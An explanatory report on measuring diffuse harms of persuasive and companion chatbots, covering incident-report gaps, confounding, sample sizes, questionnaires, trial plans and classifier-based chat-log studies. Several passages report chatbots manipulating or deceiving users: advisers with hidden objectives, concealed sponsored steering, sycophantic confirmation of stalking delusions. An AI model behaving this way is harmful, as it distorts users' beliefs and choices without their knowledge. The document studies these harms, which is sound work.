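# Detecting diffuse harms of persuasive AI from deployment data and randomized field studies

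## What a diffuse harm is and what it takes to show one

Persuasive AI is AI that changes what people believe, feel or decide by talking with them. Some of it is built to sell products or win votes. The term also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented personas, because advice and sympathy influence people even when no one intends it. Hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Laboratory studies have found measurable changes in people's beliefs after they interacted with AI systems.

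A laboratory study can establish that persuasive AI can influence people, but not how much this happens in ordinary life or whom it hurts. To find out, researchers use deployment data, which are records of real use of a released AI product (conversations, usage times, ratings), and randomized field studies, which randomly assign people to different AI conditions during everyday use. Both are harder to interpret than they look, mainly because the harms are diffuse.

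### The two forms of diffuse harm

A diffuse harm is spread thinly or rarely over many users and is visible only in aggregate. It may be a small shift in nearly everyone. For example, a chatbot that is always available and always agreeable might make each user slightly less inclined to call a friend. It may also be a severe effect in very few people, such as one user in 50,000 who comes to arrange their whole life around the chatbot. That person's family may plainly see the trouble, but they cannot tell whether the chatbot caused it or whether such cases have become more common since the chatbot arrived. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with the chatbot Claude, which would still come to about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

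One example of a diffuse harm is emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for a chatbot and distress when separated from it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Another example is a shifted choice, which is a decision the user would have made differently if the AI had behaved differently or been absent. The decision might be to buy something, turn down a job offer or vote a certain way.

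Not every change in a user is a harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then drops a bad plan has got the help they wanted. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) therefore ask that any assessment first name an adverse outcome and then examine its relation to AI use. They also describe how a harm could build up through replies that would each pass review on their own. For example, a user keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted, and each answer acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading. Over many sessions, the assistant confirms the same story, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings.

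### Why complaints and incident reports miss it

Before users can complain about a harm, they must notice it and connect it with the AI. Users who depend on an AI tend not to do this, since dependence can feel like fondness for a good product. Even regret may go unrecorded because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people who regret acting on AI advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

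The problem is worse with shifted choices, because users may notice nothing wrong and so not complain. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people choosing books towards sponsored titles. When the researchers told it to conceal its intent, only 9.5% of the products that participants identified as promoted were sponsored.

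Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage funnel that a harm must pass through to enter such a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. If half of the remaining cases got through each stage, fewer than 2% would enter the database, and half is an overestimate for slow harms.

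The same researchers tried to measure the gap for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, held three separate cases for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. They estimated that there were actually about 4 million such conversations that year. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, since news stories concern deaths and injuries while the estimate counts bad replies, most of which presumably led to neither. The estimate also applies OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots. But even if it were several times too high, the gap would still be very large. Self-harm is also among the most newsworthy chatbot harms. A subtler change, such as a man phoning his sister twice a month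 instead of three times, would not make the news.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges as a limit of its own data that growing dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists capturing large-scale impacts in incident logs among the open gaps in monitoring. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a similar gap in California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers. The law is framed around "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to aggregate computer incidents that share a root cause.

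*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting many users' accounts of using a system and analysing them together to find patterns that no single account would reveal. This helps with rare, severe harms, provided that the people harmed know that something went wrong. It does little to detect a small shift in everyone, because no individual has anything to report.

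Even a complete count of harmful conversations can't show whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous, because the total can rise while the share of conversations that go badly falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad conversations about self-harm grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support on the subject grew threefold. On those figures, the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

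### What would these users have been like otherwise?

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than light users. The chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have been lonely already and turned to chatbots for company, which would be reverse causation. Or something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may have left them both lonely and with more free time to chat. This last possibility is called confounding, where a third factor affects both AI use and the outcome, making it look as if one caused the other. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the early users of a new chatbot are unusually sociable, they may still look well connected even after losing some friends because of it.

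There is good evidence that people who need company turn to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks more often gave companionship as their reason for chatting, although the association was weak and network size had no detectable relation to how intensively people used the chatbots overall. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more social use of chatbots later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness. The apparent direction of the effect therefore depended partly on the questionnaire, and Folk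 and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Loneliness may well increase chatbot use and chatbot use may well increase loneliness.

All such studies try to estimate what the same users would have been like under different conditions. Nobody can observe this counterfactual for any one person, who either used the chatbot last month or did not. Researchers also need to specify the alternative, which could be no chatbot, last year's model, or a model that keeps suggesting a call to a friend, because a product could look harmful compared with one of these and harmless compared with another.

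Researchers can try to approximate the counterfactual by comparing users with non-users of the same age, income and earlier loneliness, but this controls only for the confounders they measured. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, described another difficulty. If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparisons within that population cannot detect the cause and will only identify the people most susceptible to it. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. A chatbot that nearly everyone uses in much the same way presents the same problem. Comparing its users with one another would identify lonely or anxious people, and it would be easy to conclude, wrongly, that their loneliness or anxiety caused the harm and the chatbot did not.

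Randomization deals with both confounding and reverse causation. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, then loneliness, divorce and everything else, measured or not, will be about equally common in the two groups at the start. A later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. But if the loneliest people quit one group and not the other (differential drop-out), the two groups are no longer comparable.

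Some people also don't follow their assignment, so trials usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. Suppose giving up a chatbot lowers a loneliness score by two points, but half the people told to give it up secretly keep using it. The intention-to-treat effect is then only one point. Excluding those people from the comparison would bring back confounding, because people who can easily give up a chatbot were probably less attached to it to begin with.

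### How a small shift becomes many people

Loneliness and dependence scales have arbitrary units, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. When scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, a change so small that neither that person nor a doctor could be expected to notice it.

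Suppose that a trait such as dependence is normally distributed and becomes a problem for anyone more than 2 SD above the average. 2.28% of people are above that line. If a chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD, the line is only 1.9 SD above the new average, and 2.87% of people are above it. That is roughly 600,000 more people with the problem for every 100 million users, an increase of about a quarter, even though each person's score rose by only 0.1 SD.

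Each person among the new cases was already close to the threshold, so anyone investigating one case would correctly find many other reasons for that person's difficulties. A case-by-case inquiry therefore misses the small shift, even when the cases are serious.

The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is unlikely. Few people will cross the line if the effect falls mainly on those far below it, but more than 600,000 might if it falls on those who are already vulnerable. An average can also hide the harm completely. If a chatbot made one user in twenty lonelier by a full SD and the other nineteen less lonely by about 0.05 SD, the average effect would be zero. Researchers can look for such harm in subgroups, but Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings unless it is designed well. With enough subgroups, chance alone will make one of them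 look harmed.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two equal groups, *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula, which with the effect d expressed in SD becomes

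n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.3 SD requires about 180 people per group. An effect of 0.1 SD requires 1,600, and one of 0.02 SD requires 40,000. The sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) also notes, so halving the effect quadruples the study. Nor is 0.02 SD too small to matter. In the example above it would push about 110,000 more people per 100 million over the line.

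Researchers need fewer participants if they measure each one several times, because comparing people with their own baselines removes much of the variation between them. For example, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detected a 0.10 SD fall in loneliness with 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks and 319 who gave it up for a day.

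A study with too little power can mislead whether or not it finds an effect. If it finds nothing, readers may take that as evidence of safety. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have different kinds of conversation. They detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness or dependence. With three modes there were roughly 327 people in each, and by the formula, groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about 0.22 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones with baseline measurements. The study could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. If a small study does find a small effect, it has probably overestimated it, because only an exaggerated estimate would have been statistically significant.

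Studies of rare and severe harms need far larger samples because they must count cases. A study needs about 235,000 people per group to detect a doubling from one case in 10,000 users to two, according to the corresponding formula for proportions. Counting also takes more people than comparing averages when the shift is small. Detecting the rise from 2.28% to 2.87% takes about 11,000 people per group if the study counts those over the line, and 1,600 if it compares averages.

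### What each method can and cannot show

No available method combines randomization, enormous samples and good measures of people's lives. Conversation logs provide enormous samples but record only what happens in the chat. Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, can measure users' lives but lose participants over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, retained 439 about a year later, and report only associations. Natural experiments use events outside the researcher's control, such as an outage or a model update, that change exposure for only some users. A/B tests randomly assign a platform's own users to one of two product versions, while recruited trials randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot in a certain way or to give it up. Some teams combine methods. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating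 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations alongside the 981-person trial and judged the two approaches highly complementary.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often a risky pattern occurs, even a very rare one, and in which kinds of conversation | What became of the user afterwards, or what the user would have done without the AI |
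| Panels | Whether AI use or loneliness changed first, over months or years | Whether an unmeasured third factor drove both |
| Natural experiments | The effect of a sudden change that users did not choose | The effect of that change apart from anything else that happened at the same time |
| A/B tests | The effect of one version against another, down to hundredths of an SD | The effect of having a chatbot at all, or harms outside the platform's own measurements |
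| Recruited trials | The effect of using or giving up a chatbot on well-being in daily life | Rare harms, very small effects, or effects on people who would never volunteer |

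## Choosing outcomes to measure

Someone who opens a chatbot forty times a day may be emotionally dependent on it or may be using it to write software, so researchers can't measure dependence by counting visits alone. Before a study can detect a change in dependence or isolation, they have to decide what to ask or record, and when. That choice can determine the result. In Folk and Dunn's year-long panel, chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one questionnaire but not on another.

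### The questionnaires in use

Most studies use scales that psychologists wrote for other purposes. Fang and colleagues used four of the scales below in their 981-person trial and printed every question. The table also includes the long UCLA form and the WHO-5, a general well-being index from the World Health Organization.

| Scale | What it measures | Format | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, long form | Feeling lonely | 20 items, scored 1 to 4 | "How often do you feel alone?" |
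| UCLA short form (ULS-8) | Feeling lonely | 8 items, scored 1 to 4 | "People are around me but not with me" |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | Number of close relatives and friends | 6 items, scored 0 to 5 | How many friends one can talk to about private matters |
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), "craving" part | Needing the chatbot, distress without it | 5 items, scored 1 to 5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" |
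| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Compulsive or excessive use | 11 items, scored 1 to 5 | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" |
| WHO-5 | Well-being over the past two weeks | 5 items, scored 0 to 5, total rescaled to 0–100 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" |

The UCLA forms do not distinguish between human and artificial company. A user who has lost touch with two friends but talks to a chatbot every evening may truthfully agree with the item "I can find companionship when I want it", and their loneliness score will improve. The Lubben scale measures isolation more directly because it counts people. But its answers come in bands, such as "five to eight". Its questions about recent contact also count anyone the respondent has heard from at least once, so going from daily calls to weekly ones would not change the score.

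The ADS-9 measures dependence on other people, and Fang and colleagues adapted it by replacing the person with a chatbot. This makes at least one item unclear. It describes "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot "distances itself", which a partner can do but which for a chatbot might mean a refused request, an outage or nothing. The wording is also so extreme that most people score near the bottom of the scale. After a week of use, the average in the trial was 1.45 out of 5 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. Scores bunched this low are a poor measure of ordinary, moderate reliance, and they are far from the bell curve assumed in calculating threshold cases. A study should therefore report how many people score above a chosen level as well as the average.

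The PCUS is modelled on addiction, and several of its items describe real damage, such as lost sleep or lost interest in other activities, but people can agree with other items without being harmed. Suppose a novelist fully agrees with three items, that thoughts about the chatbot linger, that they spend more and more time on it and that they turn to it when anxious, and fully disagrees with the other eight. They would average about 2.1, far above the trial's 1.20, without reporting any harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar problem with scales that researchers devise themselves, which may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, meaning reliance on a tool to get things done. A few questions about work would help to separate the two.

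The WHO-5 has no questions about chatbots or loneliness, so respondents can't easily guess what the study is about. But it doesn't detect effects that leave mood unchanged, such as when someone is cheerful but badly dependent on a chatbot.

### Reliability and the smallest change that matters

A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, such as a misread question or a bad night's sleep. Researchers estimate it from how closely the items agree with one another, which Cronbach's alpha measures, or from how similar people's scores are when they take the scale again. Daniel Russell, who published the current long form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1996, reported alphas of 0.89 to 0.94 and a correlation of 0.73 between scores a year apart.

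Noise makes a real effect look smaller in SD units. If the true effect is d and the reliability is r, the study will observe about d√r, and the sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 16 / (d² × r)

If a scale has a reliability of 0.7, a study needs about 2,300 people per group to detect a true effect of 0.1 SD, instead of the 1,600 it would need with perfect reliability. However, high reliability doesn't make a scale valid. People will answer five questions about needing a chatbot consistently whether their need is emotional or professional, so consistent answers don't show which need the scale measures.

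Effect sizes are easier to interpret when translated back into answers. Loneliness in the trial had an SD of 0.77 points, so a shift of 0.1 SD is equivalent to about six people in ten changing one of their eight answers by one step, say from "sometimes" to "often". Hardly any of them would call that a change in their lives. Clinical researchers try to find the smallest change that people care about. One method is to ask patients whether they feel better or worse and see how far the scores moved among those who answer "a little". For the WHO-5, a common rule of thumb is 10 points out of 100. There is no agreed figure yet for the chatbot versions of the dependence scales because they are too new.

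Applying a 10-point threshold to the average WHO-5 score would be a mistake, because the average falls by only 2 points if one person in ten falls by 20 and nobody else changes. Researchers should therefore also measure the share of people who got worse by at least 10 points, and compare it between groups because some people in any group will have a bad month.

### What people report and what they do

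Participants often guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Randomization doesn't remove it if the groups guess differently. People who have just given up a chatbot for two weeks may expect to feel better and say they do. The problem is smaller when everyone uses a chatbot and nobody knows there are two versions.

Another weakness of self-reports is that people misremember. Experience sampling reduces this problem by prompting people on their phones at random moments, several times a day, to record how they feel and whom they are with. This gives a fairly direct measure of time spent with others. But frequent prompts annoy people, and asking them five times a day whether they are alone may make them feel lonely. Mood ratings tied to chatbot sessions can't replace experience sampling because they cover too little of the day. Fang and colleagues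 had participants rate their mood before and after each day's conversation, which can reveal a brief lift but not how participants felt for the rest of the evening.

The timing of a question matters too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Every week they measured separation distress by asking participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. Distress rose over the month, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers would have missed most of the rise if they had stopped a week earlier, and might have mistaken a reaction to losing access for everyday dependence if they had asked only at the end.

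Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it is no easier to interpret. A phone can record that its owner was near other people, but those people may have been strangers on a train. A user who returns to a chatbot after a week's break may have missed it, or may just have needed help with a tax form.

What people report can also differ greatly from what they do. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang (2025) that 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. The students may have been unaware of what they were doing or unwilling to admit it, or the coding may have been too broad and counted friendly small talk that the students rightly didn't regard as companionship.

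Automated classifiers can score far more conversations than people could read. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them, each a written instruction to a language model to look for one thing, such as an assistant calling the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers screen a conversation for themes like loneliness and dependence, and the other twenty, which are narrower, run only where a related theme turns up. For the trial's conversations, one positive message was enough to flag the whole conversation, which the researchers note favours false positives in long chats. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages, with independent errors, would flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. A persona that only made people talk longer would then seem to make them more dependent. Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against a small set of examples and found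 that the scores correlated with users' survey answers. They treat the scores as descriptions of groups of users, not as precise measurements of single conversations.

The survey was also limited because it reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while the voice mode being studied was at first available only on phones.

### Why engagement can't stand in for benefit

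Companies already record time on the product, return visits and thumbs-up ratings, but these measures don't reliably show whether users are better off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role for the chatbot in managing emotions. Usage can also fall because a product has improved. For example, users spend less time with an assistant when it settles a question in one reply or persuades them to ring a friend when they are lonely.

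Satisfaction has the same defect. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey of 123 users of Replika, a companion app, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The sample was small and came from social media groups for companion users, so it is weak evidence of how common this is, but it shows that satisfaction and dependence can rise together.

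Ratings also depend on when the company collects them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (out of 100) after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. At no point did they rate the warm versions significantly more helpful. Early thumbs-up ratings would have exaggerated how much people liked the warm versions over a month, even as separation distress was growing. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o that early testers had seemed to like.

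### Addiction, attachment or neither?

Some psychologists doubt that studies of dependence on AI have measured dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes a narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

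Their standard for attachment comes from classic attachment theory, in which people want to stay close to the other, turn to them when distressed, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. The ADS-9 items cover only part of this standard, because they are about need and separation and not whether the chatbot helps its user explore. Problematic use requires that people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or carry on despite real harm.

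The review is weaker evidence that such bonds don't exist, because attachment could be present even though the twelve studies failed to demonstrate it. The review also interprets the studies without pooling their results. Its set of studies, which it describes as non-exhaustive, had to be reconstructed because the logs of the original search had not survived.

Others think the familiar concepts fit well enough. Julian De Freitas, whose work the HBS AI Institute at Harvard summarizes, argues that attachment theory already explains people's relationships with AI companions. Defenders of the addiction model point to users' reactions when a companion changes. After Replika removed erotic role play, users described grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal, while conceding that it may not be clinically diagnosable. Boles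 (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a newer study in which some users grieved when their companion's personality was updated. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* describes research in which people felt "incompleteness" without access to AI. Some researchers take this as evidence of a bond that goes beyond usefulness.

None of this settles whether people are addicted to AI companions. People grieve for a dead dog without being addicted to it, and many would feel incomplete without their phone. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when people's AI companions change or disappear, also says the evidence does not establish that emotional dependence on them is a clinical disorder.

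Better scales may help. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes one that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed specifically for AI in five studies with 1,259 people. Its 15 items separately measure emotional closeness to the AI, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. The same editorial proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss of one particular AI predicts lasting distress or disruption, beyond what the strength of the attachment and general dependence on AI already predict. This test could distinguish ordinary fondness from something worse.

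Researchers can detect a diffuse harm without first settling whether the people affected have a disorder. If a randomly assigned persona causes more people to lose sleep, or to try to cut down and fail, it has harmed them either way. But the critics do rule out calling a rise in an average dependence score "addiction" without checking which answers changed.

### An outcome plan for a warmer persona

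Suppose a company wants to give its general assistant a warmer persona. It recruits volunteers from its existing users and randomly assigns half of them to the new persona for twelve weeks, while the rest keep the old one.

The primary outcome is emotional dependence at week 12, measured as the mean of the five ADS-9 items. The scale is imperfect, but dependence is the harm that a warmer persona most plausibly causes, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased separation distress. Loneliness would be a poor primary outcome because the persona could make people feel less lonely while making them more dependent on it.

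Four secondary outcomes show whether any added dependence comes with other harms: the UCLA short form, the PCUS, the WHO-5 and the share of experience-sampling prompts at which participants are with other people. This share replaces the Lubben scale because few people gain or lose close friends in twelve weeks. Analyses of usage, ratings, classifier scores and subgroups are exploratory, so they can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. The main analysis does not adjust for minutes of use, because the persona may change those minutes and adjusting for them could hide part of its effect.

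Participants fill in all the scales before the switch and again at weeks 4, 8 and 12. The baseline comes before the switch because Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week with the assigned chatbot, so their baseline included any change during that week. Experience sampling runs for one week before the switch and again in week 11. The company takes the week-12 measurements before it reminds anyone that the persona is about to disappear, and it sends a last questionnaire a month later. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD on a scale with a reliability of 0.8, it needs 2,000 people per group at the end, so it recruits 2,500 per group in case a fifth drop out.

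Before collecting data, the researchers pre-register the study by filing a dated plan with a public registry. The plan states the outcomes, time points, exclusion rules and analysis. This stops them from choosing, perhaps without noticing, whichever outcome gives the result they hoped for. A pre-registered study can still include many tests. Fang and colleagues registered four main outcomes and questions that imply four comparisons between conditions for each outcome, which makes 16 tests. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

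If the company has a single primary outcome, it can test it at the usual 5% level. For the secondary outcomes it can, as Kirk and colleagues did, control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it declares significant. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the persona had no effect. Suppose the four p-values, in ascending order, are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. The researchers compare them in turn with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, which are one to four quarters of 5%. They find the largest p-value that is below its limit, here 0.030, and declare that result and the two with smaller p-values significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction would compare all four with 0.0125 and accept only the first. That strictness is risky in a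 search for harm, because a missed effect may reach millions of users.

The plan also has to state what result would count as reassuring. It could allow the persona's release only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on dependence (the range of effects compatible with the data) lies below 0.1 SD and no secondary outcome has clearly worsened. This is a better rule than requiring "no significant difference", which a study with too little power could easily find even if the persona increased dependence.

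## Estimating how common risky conversations are from chat logs

The trial of the warmer persona, with 5,000 people, would be far too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. For harms that rare, researchers turn to the many millions of conversations that AI companies store. Staff could not read them all, and most users would not want them to, so AI models do almost all of the reading. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot confirmed a delusion. This percentage is easy to produce but can be badly wrong, because when a pattern is rare, even a good classifier may raise more false alarms than true ones.

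### How a log study works

These studies follow the approach of Clio, an Anthropic tool that sorts conversations with Claude into thousands of topics that analysts can browse without opening the conversations themselves. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimate that running the tool on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Sharma and colleagues built on Clio to study how AI can undermine users' judgement, adding models that grade each conversation.

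The study began with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Random sampling matters because the conversations that users report or rate are unusual. However, a single week may not represent the rest of the year. For example, people may quarrel with their families more just before Christmas.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then screened the sample and discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as plain coding help. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think an AI should empower such users. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

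A larger and more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each thing the researchers wanted to measure. Its long written instructions covered, for example, how to grade the distortion of a user's beliefs: it had to consider how much was at stake, how confident the AI's replies were and whether the user pushed back, and ignore deliberate role-play. To set the boundaries between grades, the researchers had another model generate borderline examples, which a researcher graded until the boundaries seemed clear. The grades therefore roughly reflect that researcher's judgment of severity.

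The grades measure how common a pattern is but don't describe it, so Opus also wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the descriptions into groups. It picks a set of central points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then summarized each group, using illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotes.

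Clio has four privacy safeguards. The model that summarizes conversations and the model that summarizes groups of them both have instructions to leave out private details. The software drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model deletes finished summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

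Dropping small groups also removes rare patterns, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding them. Grading the conversations first partly solves this, because a pattern too rare to form a group among a million ordinary conversations can form one among a few thousand that a model has already picked out.

The last step is to compare the models' work with human judgement. People who checked 200 of Clio's conversation summaries found that 96% were accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations, which left out some of the topics discussed. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 84% of a second set about disturbing topics. But recognizing that a conversation is about a divorce is much easier than judging whether the AI distorted someone's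 view of their husband, so these results do not show that the grades in the later study are accurate.

### What the Claude study found

Sharma and colleagues graded conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. They measured potential because one can seldom tell from a transcript what a user's values are or what the user did next.

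| Kind of potential | What happens | Example of a severe case | Moderate or severe conversations that the researchers grouped | Signs that the distortion really occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI's replies could give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 7,200 (0.5% of the sample) | 0.048% of the sample |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | 7,883 (0.5%) | None found |
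| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or actions | The AI makes many decisions for the user in several areas of life | 13,172 (0.9%) | 0.018% of the sample |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The AI agreed with what the user already believed, or claimed certainty it could not have, far more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Its unfounded claims of certainty were typically about what another person was thinking. These conversations tended to escalate, with the AI confirming a user's suspicion and the user returning with a larger one. In one group of severe cases, the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organized stalking, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING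 GUN". Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed at the same level.

Some users evidently acted on what they had read. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements about a conspiracy, and most showed no regret. Others sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think their figures for such cases are probably lower bounds, because so much harm goes unnoticed or unreported. The figures are lower bounds only if the classifier raised few false alarms. The researchers tuned it on only a handful of real examples, and they argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones while they were searching for those examples.

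They also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Attachment and reliance are the conditions closest to emotional dependence. The researchers grouped 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment and 3,850 with moderate or severe signs of reliance, each a little under 0.3% of the sample. Some attached users kept anniversaries with the AI and wrote files to preserve its "memory" of them, and some reliant users asked it whether to shower or eat first.

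All four conditions were associated with more disempowerment potential. Some of this association may be an artefact, because the same model graded the conditions and the disempowerment potential from the same text, and a conversation that seems alarming in one respect may get higher grades in others.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture and under 1% on software development. Software accounted for around 40% of the conversations, which lowers the overall average. ChatGPT's mix of topics may be quite different. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that about 15% of chats seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other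 interpersonal problems. A service with more of these conversations would have a higher overall rate even if its model behaved exactly like Claude. The rates by topic are therefore more useful to other companies than the average, because each company can reweight them to match its own users.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of risky conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are risky and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a million conversations, 1,000 are risky, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 4,995. It therefore flags 5,895 conversations, or 0.59% of the total, and only about 15% of those are risky. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence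 would overstate the prevalence almost sixfold.

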